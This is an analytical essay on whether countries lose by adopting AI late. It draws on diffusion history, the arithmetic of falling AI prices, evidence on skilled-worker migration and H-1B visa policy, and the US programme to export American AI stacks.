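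Countries that adopt technology late can still catch up, as Japan and several of its neighbours did. Japan was decades late with engine-powered ships, but it adopted twentieth-century technologies about as fast as the United States did. Its income per person rose from 42% of the OECD average in 1870 to 26% above it in 1980, according to Comin and Hobijn. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore adopted many early technologies later than sub-Saharan Africa, but adopted those invented after 1950 about as fast as rich countries. Latin America went the other way, from adopting earlier than average before 1950 to later than average afterwards. In East Asia, quicker adoption may have been partly a result of growth.

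In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that gaps between countries in the use of a typical technology narrowed by about 4% a year, a rate that leaves half of a gap after 17 years. Convergence was three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. This and Comin and Mestieri's finding can both be true if gaps start wider for newer technologies but narrow as each technology ages.

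Mobile networks are the usual example of a country skipping a stage. Many poor countries never built a full network of telephone lines and went straight to mobile masts. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, extended Comin and Mestieri's work to 31 technologies, including recent mobile networks. They estimated that depth of use in developing economies was 53% of the level in advanced ones across all the technologies, but 110% for second-generation (2G) mobile networks, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G.

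Those network figures count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. In the same study, depth of use was only about 43% for mobile phones and 44% for the internet. Poor countries did skip telephone lines, but they gained network coverage sooner than they gained use of it. Fink and colleagues also found that depth of use has begun to converge for technologies invented since 1990, but that finding is based on the same three generations of mobile network.

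A country might skip some office software in the same way if farmers or shopkeepers go straight to a spoken AI assistant on a phone. They would still need electricity and a signal, and the assistant would have to speak their language well.

### Electric motors and the wait for productivity

Even countries that adopt a technology early can wait decades for most of the gains. In 1990, economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. The economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric power in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, published that year. America's first central power station opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half, and manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

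In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. When owners first bought electric motors, many put a large one where the steam engine had been and kept the shaft and belts. This saved some fuel. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this required new factories and engineers who knew how to design them, and an owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to hurry.

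Many offices now use AI the way those owners used their first motors. They write the same reports faster and send them through the same chain of approvals.

David's history suggests that a country loses more from delay at some stages than at others. A country whose factories bought their first motors in 1905 instead of 1895 probably lost little output, but one that rebuilt its factories in 1935 instead of 1925 would have lost much more. Yet a country cannot safely wait for the profitable stage of a technology, because engineers and managers learn how to redesign the work partly by using the early, disappointing versions.

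AI need not take 40 years. Firms can install software without putting up a new building, and they can replace it in weeks. Changing who may approve a loan or sign off a diagnosis takes longer, because it involves professional bodies, insurers and sometimes legislation. Fink and colleagues say the need for new skills and the reorganisation of businesses are among the factors that slow technologies down even after they arrive.

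### Does late adoption make a country weaker?

Osborne said slow adopters would be weaker as well as poorer. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, partly supports him. Ding emphasizes how widely a country spreads a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is useful in almost every industry. He argues that this matters more to national power than inventing the important technologies and dominating the new industries, which many accounts focus on.

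Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of the chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries. In the late twentieth century, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. It did not, which Ding attributes to the wider spread of computers through the American economy. In his account, countries spread a technology by training many ordinary engineers, which matters more than having a few brilliant inventors.

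If Ding is right, a country without a frontier AI company can still gain strength from AI, as Osborne claimed. But Ding's theory gives less support to Osborne's urgency, because the technologies in Ding's cases took decades to spread, and the countries that benefited most were not always the first to use them. A government that followed Ding's advice would probably put more effort into technical colleges than into signing an early contract for chatbots.

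Ding's theory rests on only three cases, and each has other explanations. The United States had far more people, land and minerals than Britain, and would probably have overtaken it even without better machine tools. The theory is also about rivalry between great powers. Denmark will not become one by using AI well, and its security depends more on its allies than on its use of AI. The theory may also be a poor fit for military uses of AI, because a state could gain an advantage from a few very capable systems, for instance in cyberattacks, long before its ordinary firms had changed how they work.

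### The arithmetic of waiting

AI is getting cheaper quickly, so a government can save money by waiting. The research group Epoch AI measured the fall in cost by finding the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts the fall at about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, reaching 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

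At that rate, work that costs $1 million now would cost about $77,000 in a year. If the work is a one-time job, such as using AI to transcribe a national archive's old land records, waiting a year would save about $923,000. The archive should wait unless having the records a year earlier is worth more than that, which it might be if farmers need them to borrow against their land.

The calculation is different for a service that a country will need every year, such as writing up hospital appointments. If hospitals start using AI for this now, they pay $1 million this year and $77,000 next year. If they wait a year, they still pay the $77,000 next year, but they save the $1 million and miss this year's benefits. If those benefits are worth $1.5 million, waiting leaves the hospitals $500,000 worse off. For such a service, a falling price is no reason to wait when this year's benefits are worth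 more than this year's price.

Falling prices are a good reason to avoid long fixed-price contracts. A three-year contract at $1 million a year costs $3 million. If prices fall 13-fold each year, buying one year at a time costs about $1.08 million.

Training and reorganisation change the result again, because they take years and their cost does not fall as AI's does. A hypothetical tax office has to spend $1 million a year for two years on retraining staff and changing procedures. Once it starts using AI fully, the benefits are worth $500,000 in the first year, $1.5 million in the second and $3 million a year after that. The AI costs $1 million in year 1 and, in each later year, a thirteenth of the previous year's cost. The table compares three plans, ignoring interest. In the third, the office begins the training now but runs only a small trial, which costs $50,000 and brings no benefit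 in the first year.

| Net gain, thousands of dollars | Start fully now | Wait a year | Train now with a small trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | −1,500 | 0 | −1,050 |
| Year 2 | 423 | −577 | 423 |
| Year 3 | 2,994 | 494 | 2,994 |
| Year 4 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Year 5 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 7,917 | 5,917 | 8,367 |

Waiting costs the tax office $2 million over the five years. It saves the first year's AI bill of $1 million, but everything else happens a year later, so the office loses one year of the full $3 million benefit. If the full benefit were worth less than $1 million a year, waiting would save money. The small trial does best because the office starts the slow part early and buys most of its AI after the price has dropped. That result assumes, optimistically, that staff learn as much from a trial as from full use. It also assumes that the new procedures will still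 suit next year's AI. If they don't, the office may have to pay to reorganise twice, which makes waiting look better.

All of this depends on how fast prices fall, and estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall, based on the listed prices of 3,208 models. The table shows what each estimate implies for a $1 million bill.

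| What the estimate measures | Source | Cost a year later |
|---|---|---|
| A level of performance that AI has only just reached | Roodman and Bye | $13,000 |
| A given level of performance, on average | Roodman and Bye | $77,000 |
| A level that AI reached two years ago | Roodman and Bye | $213,000 |
| A given level of performance | Gundlach and colleagues | $100,000 to $200,000 |
| Listed prices, adjusted for quality | Zhu | $480,000 |
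| Listed prices of the same models | Zhu | $905,000 |
| A completed task | Zhu | About $1 million |

The researchers disagree partly because Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that can do the job, while Zhu covers the wider market. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models use many more tokens per task, which cancelled out the lower price per token. A buyer content with last year's performance can therefore save a great deal by waiting, but one who always wants the newest model may save nothing. A buyer who stays with the same model saves only about 10%, so most of the saving goes to customers who can switch.

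None of these figures is precise. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market, and answering exam questions is very different from running a tax office. Zhu's estimate is sensitive to the choice of tests. Excluding tests whose questions may have been in the models' training data changes the quality-adjusted figure by about two-thirds.

A government has the most reason to delay large, one-off projects that nobody urgently needs, and the least reason to delay training, tidying up records, and services whose benefits already exceed their cost.

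### What could make AI different

Steamships and electric motors may be poor guides to AI if it improves much faster than they did. The faster AI raises incomes, the more income a country loses from a given delay. If AI added ten percentage points a year to growth, a country three years behind would be about 25% poorer than if it had kept pace. That is far more growth than the IMF or the OECD forecasts, but their forecasts mostly assume AI that helps with existing tasks. An AI that could do most jobs, or make scientific discoveries at many times the present rate, might have much larger effects.

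Fast progress also helps countries catch up. A country that adopts AI late can buy the current model without having paid for the earlier ones, whereas a country that adopted railways late still had to lay all its own track. Some of what early users learned will be out of date by then, such as the elaborate wording that earlier models often needed to interpret a question correctly.

AI companies use their own models to help develop the next ones, so a lead in building AI could grow. This reasoning applies much less to a lead in using AI. When a company in California releases a better model, a hospital in Portugal can use it whether it became a customer five years ago or last week. This would change if companies kept their best models for themselves or governments restricted who could buy them, but adopting early would not necessarily protect a country from either.

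Firms that adopt AI first may also build a lead by investing their extra profits, collecting useful records of their own work, and winning foreign customers who are hard to win back. This lead would keep growing only if adopting early permanently raised a country's growth rate, rather than bringing forward a gain that others get later. Researchers have so far measured gains of a few percent at firms that use AI, but have not shown that early adopters keep pulling further ahead. Most firms have used generative AI for only a short time, so it is too soon to rule this out.

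These possibilities justify some precautions. Training staff and running small trials cost little compared with a national budget, and a country that has done both can expand its use of AI quickly if the technology turns out to be as powerful as its makers expect. The case for spending heavily now is weaker, because a country that buys large amounts of current AI will still have to buy newer systems later.

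### The narrow window for poor countries

The World Bank's August 2026 report also warned that developing countries have a "narrow window to embrace AI", according to a headline in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper (Fitzgerald, 2026). The newspaper added that low-income economies should seize a "golden opportunity".

The World Bank bases its optimism on how quickly AI is spreading. It says the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. ChatGPT was getting half its traffic from middle-income countries within six months of launch. The World Bank believes AI can do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, mainly by making expert knowledge available where there are few experts. In its examples, farmers get better weather forecasts and health workers screen patients faster.

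This is a good argument that AI offers poor countries an opportunity, but it does not show that the opportunity will soon end. Shorter delays and falling prices suggest the opposite, since a country that misses this year's AI can probably buy a better and cheaper version in a few years. The traffic figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. Middle-income countries have about three-quarters of the world's people, so half of the traffic was less than their share, and the figure excludes the poorest countries. The history of the internet is another reason for caution, because it also reached poor countries quickly, but they then used it far less than rich countries did.

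The World Bank itself says AI works best with reliable infrastructure, good schools, strong institutions and data in local languages. Developing countries are often short of all four, and governments cannot build school systems within a narrow window. Without these conditions, the Bank says, the effect on productivity and growth will be "slow to materialize".

Countries that hope to grow by selling office services abroad, as the Philippines did, could still lose the chance. AI might leave little of that business for a country planning to enter it in the 2030s, though adopting AI sooner at home would not necessarily prevent that.

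Comparing what a country saves by waiting with what it loses suggests that poor countries should hurry with some kinds of AI and not with others. The World Bank recommends "small AI", low-cost tools that people can reach through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. These are already cheap, so a country saves little by waiting for the price to fall, and a farmer who gets a poor forecast this year cannot redo the season. A national AI model or a large data centre is expensive now, and the chips may be out of date before the country has enough engineers to use them. The World Bank also advises starting with existing tools and then adapting them to local conditions, which it expects to bring the biggest benefits. Building frontier models requires the most money and skill.

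## Do skilled workers leave countries that are slow to adopt AI?

Osborne said that a country left behind in AI would have a workforce less willing to stay. But nearly all the evidence on AI and migration concerns the few workers who build AI systems, and not, for example, nurses, welders or accountants. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the Berlin think tank Interface, followed 1.6 million technical AI professionals, fewer than three in every thousand of the 616 million workers in the database it used.

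Slow adoption would affect different parts of a workforce differently:

- People who build AI, such as researchers and machine-learning engineers, need laboratories and employers that do this work. A country could lack both even if most of its population used ChatGPT.
- Skilled workers who use AI, such as programmers, lawyers and designers, fit Osborne's argument best, because adoption changes their daily work and perhaps their pay.
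- Everyone else would have a reason to leave only if slow adoption held down wages or public services across the whole economy.

### Reasons to go and reasons to stay

A country that adopts AI slowly could lose skilled workers if pay rises faster elsewhere. But AI would add little to the already huge pay gap between poor and rich countries. The median advertised software salary in the Indian state of Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru, is $12,000, while the American median is $131,450, according to Interface. In the IMF's high estimate, AI raises output over ten years by 5.4% in the United States and 3.0% in emerging Asia. If salaries rose by the same percentages, American pay would go from 11.0 to 11.2 times Indian pay. Few engineers would emigrate because of a change that small.

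The claim is more plausible for moves between rich countries. Suppose Dutch firms pay engineers 20% more than Italian firms do. If AI added 5% to Dutch pay and nothing to Italian pay, the difference would grow to 26%. An Italian can move to Amsterdam without a visa, so a change of that size might persuade some people to go.

Workers may also care about the AI tools themselves. A programmer whose employer forbids AI could worry that she is missing skills that other employers want. She can usually change jobs within her own country, or pay for a subscription and practise at home. These options work less well where every employer is slow to adopt AI. A start-up that sells AI products may also move abroad to be near its customers and take its staff along.

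Many skilled workers stay because they have partners with jobs, children at school or parents who need care. Rich countries also limit work visas. Some engineers can work remotely for foreign companies, and Bengaluru has more than 880 "global capability centres", where multinationals employ local staff. AI may also be removing the junior jobs that many migrants take when they first move to a rich country. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of AI by Stanford University's HAI institute.

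### Where AI specialists go

LinkedIn tracks how many of the members it classes as AI talent move into and out of each country. Stanford HAI publishes the difference between arrivals and departures per 10,000 LinkedIn members. The table compares this difference with Microsoft's estimates of AI use for countries that have both figures.

| Country | Working-age people using AI, early 2026 | Net gain of AI talent per 10,000 LinkedIn members, 2025 |
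|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 4.40 |
| Spain | 44.2% | 0.23 |
| United States | 31.3% | 1.22 |
| Denmark | 31.2% | 0.45 |
| Germany | 31.1% | 0.17 |

The UAE leads on both measures, as Osborne's claim would predict. But the United States, Denmark and Germany use AI at almost the same rate, and the United States gained specialists seven times as fast as Germany. Spain uses AI far more than any of those three and gained fewer specialists than two of them. Even the UAE is a doubtful example, because it does not tax salaries and attracts skilled people of every kind. *Top Talent Tracker* (2026), from the consulting firm BCG, counts nearly 194,000 highly skilled arrivals there.

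These migration figures are rough, and another chart in the same Stanford chapter gives different ones for 2025. The UAE's gain is higher there, at 6.52, but the American gain is 0.92, below Germany's 1.09, so the American lead over Germany in the table may not be real. In both charts, Spain gained specialists more slowly than the United States and Denmark, despite using AI more. The other chart also includes countries with net losses. Hungary's was the largest, at 2.74 per 10,000 members, although Hungarians use AI more than Americans do by Microsoft's estimate. South Korea had a small net loss in a year when its use of AI rose steeply.

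The data company Zeki uses a narrower measure, identifying AI authors and inventors outside China by their papers, datasets and models. Using Zeki's data, Stanford HAI found that the number moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Slow adoption is a poor explanation for the drop, because Americans were using AI more during that last year. Some of the drop may reflect a delay in the records, since researchers who have just moved may not yet have published anything from their new address. In 2025, Canada and Singapore lost people by Zeki's count but gained them by LinkedIn's, so whether a country gains or loses people can depend on who is counted.

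Slightly more technology workers now move from the United States to Europe than the other way, according to Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* (2026). Moves have slowed in both directions, but those to the United States have slowed more. Catherine Schneider, who worked on the Interface study, told the publication that workers were reacting to the American immigration climate, and also mentioned quality of life and safety. Layoffs at technology companies may have contributed. None of these reasons has much to do with how widely a country uses AI.

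Interface's figures for single countries are hard to accept as they stand. Interface reports that the number of AI researchers and engineers grew by 65% in Germany and 117% in Italy in a year, while it fell by 45% in France. The data come from public sources and online profiles, and Science|Business cautions that some of the swings may come from the method. French visa records also show a decline, but a much smaller one, with long-term talent visas down 7.9% in 2025.

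Europe may also be gaining workers overall while losing its most experienced ones. Euronews (2026) reported that Europe has about 30% more AI professionals per head than the United States, but senior ones leave in greater numbers than they arrive. Most of Europe's departing researchers, engineers and founders go to the United States, Britain or the Gulf for better opportunities. They are probably attracted by a particular job at a particular company.

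### Top researchers and their laboratories

The Global AI Talent Tracker, from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, is the most detailed record of where elite researchers study and work. It samples researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about one paper in five. It treats the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin, which is usually right but misclassifies anyone who went abroad for that degree. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the institute's update, still ranked the United States as the top destination for these researchers to work.

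America's lead over China in AI researchers has narrowed, however. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, report that 59% of the 675 authors sampled in 2019 were at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. In the 2022 sample, the shares were 42% and 28%. Universities, salaries and research laboratories had drawn the 2019 group to America. Adoption of generative AI cannot explain the American lead that year, because ChatGPT was not released until three years later.

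Sheehan and Zhuang then looked up the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and were at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Few returned even though many Chinese researchers faced visa delays and suspicion of spying in those years. China seems to have gained mainly because more of its researchers never left.

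Sheehan and Zhuang suggest that one reason is the rise of Chinese companies and universities where people can do frontier research without moving abroad and working in a second language. This is the part of the migration data that comes closest to supporting Osborne, since a country that became good at AI kept more of its experts. But those experts stayed near organisations that build models, and a government doesn't create one by buying ChatGPT for its civil servants, though it may create some work for local engineers who adapt the product to local needs.

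### Visas

Companies in the United States hire many foreign graduates on the H-1B visa, which has an annual quota of 85,000 for most private employers. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee for each new H-1B worker hired from abroad. By late February 2026, only 70 employers had paid it, for 85 workers. The Cato Institute's *Trump's Other Tariff*, citing Bloomberg Law's count, reports that petitions for such workers were down 87% on a year earlier. *DHS Is Adding Another $100K Tax on H‑1B Visas* (Bier, 2026) reports that visas issued abroad to H-1B workers and their families fell by 77%. Bier and the Cato Institute favour more immigration, but the fall is so large that there is little doubt the number of visas went down.

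Even so, National Immigration Forum's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program* (2026) found that employers filled all 85,000 places in the next year's quota, although American consulates received 91% fewer petitions between September 2025 and May 2026. Recruiters had turned to foreign graduates already in the United States, whom the fee did not cover. An engineer in Hyderabad therefore had a much smaller chance of getting a visa, though an Indian student in Texas may have had a better one.

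India is most exposed to these changes. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) estimates that the fee would apply to 71% of applications for Indian workers but only 16% of those for Chinese workers, more of whom have studied in America. The government has also replaced the random draw for places with one that gives better-paid jobs up to four entries. In the group's simulations, the two changes together cut India's share of places from 66.8% to between 55.7% and 63.5%. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many employers would pay the fee. That depends on whether they save money by hiring H-1B workers. *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand* (Borjas, 2026) finds that these workers earn 16% less than comparable Americans, though other economists dispute the calculation.

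A federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reported. The government is not collecting it during the appeal. In August the administration proposed a new fee of $103,265, which would also cover workers already in the country. It is also considering a charge of about $100,000 for foreign graduates who want work experience after their degrees.

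That last proposal could matter most in the long run, because many skilled migrants first arrive as students. According to the National Immigration Forum, roughly three-quarters of temporary visa holders who earned American doctorates in science and engineering were still in the United States five years later. Their home countries often lost them when they chose a graduate school, before they had worked for an employer that might be slow to adopt AI.

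### When leaving hurts the home country

Losing skilled workers does not always harm a country. Docquier and Rapoport reviewed four decades of research in *Globalization, Brain Drain, and Development* (2012) and concluded that skilled emigration does not necessarily leave a country with fewer educated people, and that emigrants' contacts can benefit the economy back home.

Emigration can leave a country with more skilled workers, because the prospect of a job abroad can lead more people to study. Suppose 100 students a year would train as engineers if nobody could emigrate, and the chance of a foreign salary raises that to 140. The country ends up with 110 new engineers a year if 30 of them leave, but only 90 if 50 leave. The result depends on how many more students train and how many graduates leave.

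Beine, Docquier and Rapoport (2008) studied 127 countries for *Brain Drain and Human Capital Formation in Developing Countries* and found that the prospect of emigration encouraged education. Countries with few educated people and low emigration rates tended to gain overall. More countries lost than gained, but the largest developing countries were among those that gained. Small countries are at greater risk because they tend to lose a larger share of their graduates.

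Comparisons across so many countries leave room for other explanations, so later economists have looked for sudden changes in visa rules. In *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital*, Abarcar and Theoharides (2024) found that when the United States admitted more Filipino nurses, nursing enrolment in the Philippines jumped, and nine additional nurses qualified for each one who left. However, the pass rate in the licensing exam fell, so quality declined somewhat.

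A country can expand nursing schools within a few years but cannot quickly replace an engineer with 15 years' experience or a company founder. Losing a few such people could do harm out of proportion to their number, unless they come back or stay involved from abroad. A post from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, urges governments to draw on their emigrants to enter new industries. Yang Zhilin returned to China after earning a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

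This research means Osborne's warning needs separate evidence that slow adoption makes skilled workers leave and that their leaving harms the country. Even if more people did leave, a large country might suffer little harm, while a small one that already sees many of its graduates emigrate could suffer badly.

### India

India uses AI heavily, but many of its skilled workers leave. OpenAI ranks it among the top five countries for use of thinking capabilities per subscriber. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that 84% of Indian students used generative AI in 2025, up 40 percentage points in two years. BCG counts about 357,000 highly skilled people leaving India and 132,000 arriving, the largest net outflow of any country.

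Indian-trained specialists also became a larger part of the AI workforce abroad while AI use in India was growing. Interface found that between 2024 and 2025 their share rose from 15.6% to 19.0% in the United States, from 28.2% to 33.4% in the UAE and from 21.9% to 29.8% in Ireland.

Even more people might have left India without access to AI at home, so its example does not disprove Osborne's claim. OpenAI's ranking also describes paying subscribers, and about half of India's AI users live in ten cities that hold less than a tenth of its people. But engineers are concentrated in some of those cities, including Bengaluru and Hyderabad. If good access to AI were enough to keep skilled people at home, the effect should be easiest to see there.

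Higher pay abroad probably explains why it is not. The H-1B applicants who would have to pay the new fee, four-fifths of them Indian, had job offers averaging about $106,000 a year, according to the Penn Wharton Budget Model. That is almost nine times the salary that Karnataka advertises, before allowing for the higher cost of living in America. Using AI well at home may even make it easier for workers to leave, since foreign employers want that experience.

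India is adding AI specialists much faster than it is losing them. Zeki put its net outflow of AI authors and inventors at 16.9 in 2025, the largest in the dataset, and ThePrint called this a brain drain. The figure is a 12-month rolling average. If it averages monthly moves, as seems likely, India lost about 200 people over the year, or 0.4% of its 50,460 authors and inventors. That loss could still matter if it included a few outstanding people. Meanwhile, the share of Indian LinkedIn members classed as AI talent grew by 120% between 2019 and 2025.

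Emigration may even have helped India build the workforce that now uses AI so intensively. In *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream* (2017), Khanna and Morales argue that the chance of an American visa drew Indian students into computer science from the 1990s. Because the United States capped visas, many of these students stayed in India and worked in its growing software industry. New visa limits could again help that industry grow. CSIS, another Washington think tank, warns in *Practical H-1B Reforms to Serve U.S. Economic Interests* that the limits will push American firms to move work abroad, and India would be an obvious destination. But if Indian students come to believe that America is closed to them, fewer may choose to study computing.

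### Testing the claim

Nobody appears to have published a study that links AI adoption in a country or region to emigration. Some research comes close, such as *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026), which examines how AI workers move between firms but not whether people leave countries where firms use little AI.

Most of the data for a better test already exist. Online career profiles record when people change country and what work they do, and surveys can measure how much each occupation uses AI. Researchers could compare emigration among workers whose jobs suit AI with emigration among other workers, in fast-adopting and slow-adopting countries, before and after late 2022. The European Union would be a good place to start because its citizens can move between member states without a visa, so sudden changes like the American fee would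 not obscure the result.

The table shows how the comparison would work, using invented numbers for the share of each occupation that emigrates in a year.

| Invented example | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers, slow-adopting country | 2.0% | 2.6% | +0.6 |
| Electricians, slow-adopting country | 1.0% | 1.2% | +0.2 |
| Programmers, fast-adopting country | 2.0% | 2.2% | +0.2 |
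| Electricians, fast-adopting country | 1.0% | 1.1% | +0.1 |

Programmers' annual emigration rate rose by 0.4 percentage points more than electricians' in the slow-adopting country, and by 0.1 points more in the fast-adopting one. The difference of 0.3 points, or three extra programmers per thousand each year, would be an estimate of slow adoption's effect. Comparing programmers with electricians removes the influence of anything that affects both equally, such as a housing shortage or an unpopular government.

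Cause and effect could still run the other way. Keen users of AI may be the people most likely to emigrate, so a country could have low adoption because they have already left. Researchers could address this by studying changes in AI use whose causes are unrelated to migration, such as the rise in South Korea after the release of GPT-5, which was better at Korean. If adoption keeps people at home, emigration should then have fallen among Korean office workers relative to tradespeople. The effect might take years to appear, since few people move abroad within months of getting a better tool at work.

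Governments could get some evidence sooner by surveying skilled workers who have recently left. They could ask whether these workers would have stayed for better AI tools at the same salary, and whether they would have stayed for a higher salary with the same tools.

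## Must a country choose between American and Chinese AI?

OpenAI made the two-supplier claim in writing two months before Osborne spoke in Delhi. In December 2025 Benjamin Schwartz, its head of infrastructure partnerships and policy, told the US Commerce Department that the world was converging on two AI "stacks", one American and one Chinese. A stack is everything an AI service needs, from chips to finished applications. Schwartz wrote that every country would end up on one of them "whether they choose to or not", according to Washington Technology's *Industry calls for US leadership in AI as a democratic imperative* (2025). Sam Altman had told senators in May 2025 that he wanted the whole world on an American stack, according to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell Democratic AI*.

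Schwartz called the Chinese stack closed and the American one democratic. He may have meant the political systems, because for the models themselves the description is nearly backwards. The most capable models that anyone can download are Chinese, while OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the parameters of their best models.

### The case for two suppliers

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, and Chinese companies come next. Stanford HAI's 2025 review counted 40 notable models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from the whole of Europe. Computing power was even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity of the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. The totals have grown a lot since then, but no third country has come close to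 the two leaders.

Private investment is even more lopsided. Stanford HAI counted $109 billion going into American AI companies in 2024, $9 billion into Chinese ones and $4.5 billion into British ones. By that count China is much closer to Britain than to the United States, though the figures leave out Chinese state funding. China is the second supplier because of the models its companies have built, often with much less money than their American rivals.

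Few other governments could pay to develop the most advanced AI. Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and Epoch AI estimated a year later that the cost of the largest training runs was growing about 2.4-fold a year. Companies rarely publish these costs, so outside estimates could be well off. DeepSeek put the computing cost of its V3 model's final training run at under $6 million, but that excluded earlier research and failed experiments. The World Bank puts the cost of creating the most advanced systems from scratch in the billions of dollars. For comparison, the whole economy of Benin, in West Africa, produces less than $30 billion a year.

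The hardware that runs AI models comes from more countries than the models do. Nvidia designs most of the chips, but factories in Taiwan make them, using memory from South Korea and machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking equipment. American AI therefore depends partly on foreign suppliers, but this gives other countries less freedom than it might seem, because US export rules also cover many chips made abroad.

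A government that insists on the best available model is therefore choosing between American companies, with China as the fallback. Schwartz did not address whether a government needs the best model.

### Washington's export programme

Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who attacked the European Union's AI Act in Delhi, also told the summit that the administration wanted the rest of the world to use American AI. That was already official policy. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which aimed to secure continued American dominance in technology and, as quoted by CyberScoop, to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide".

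The order created the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department runs. By November 2026 the department was calling it the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" short for "Super Intelligence". Consortia of companies assemble full-stack packages, and American diplomats offer the approved ones to foreign buyers from what officials call a menu. The department received 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026) and named the first 33 consortia on 16 November (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). From 30 November, companies could also apply to have a single deal approved without offering a full stack.

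The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the Commerce Department's terms. "Country of concern" is a category in American defence law. Simpson Thacher's client memo, *Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), summarises the effect as excluding Chinese companies and technologies.

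| Part of the package | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers, cloud services and networking | The department presumes that 51% American content by value is enough |
| Data, security and applications | No supplier from a country of concern, or under the control of one |
| AI models | An owner that is at least 51% American |
| Open-weight models | May come from a foreign developer if an American firm installs and supports them, but never from a country of concern |

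Each consortium needs an American company as its "anchor member" to organise the group and submit the proposal, according to the American AI Exports Program's website. The programme supported OpenAI's agreement with Chile, and in announcing it OpenAI called itself an "anchor partner", presumably meaning the same thing. So the deal, which OpenAI presented as a way for Chile to advance its own ambitions, also served an American policy of spreading American AI.

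The programme is less rigid than its slogans suggest. A consortium has to offer all five layers (the table combines some of them), but a buyer doesn't have to take them all. The conditions apply to what sellers put in a package, so a country could buy American chips and security software and still run a Chinese model for other work, unless its contract or an export licence ruled that out. The benefits to sellers are also modest. A chosen consortium may get introductions to foreign officials, quicker review of export licences and help applying for federal finance, but the department guarantees none of these.

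Foreign companies can also take part. In exceptional cases, a "National Champion Enterprise" can supply the model or most of the hardware, but only in a package for its own country. An Indian company, for instance, could supply the model for a package in India but not for one in Kenya. *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, had warned against treating the stack as either purely American or open to foreigners, noting that American companies already work in both ways at once.

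Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who went to OpenAI, explained why Washington wanted to sell a whole AI stack. In Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*, he worried that the United States might help to pay for data centres abroad whose owners then ran Chinese models on them. America would sell more chips and still suffer a strategic loss. This could happen only if countries can mix American and Chinese parts, and Washington sells packages partly because mixing them is so easy.

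The department also considers a proposal stronger if the foreign buyer is choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. This gives governments a reason to keep considering a Chinese bid, since Washington will probably work harder for a customer it might lose. It is less certain that the programme changes many decisions. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to prevent the programme from becoming a way to approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

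### Three replies in Delhi

Mark Surman of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, said in Delhi that the choice between American and Chinese AI was false and suited the companies concerned. It does suit them, because if a minister believes these are the only options and distrusts China, OpenAI has to beat only a few American rivals. Surman has an interest too, because Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, which people can inspect, change and run for themselves.

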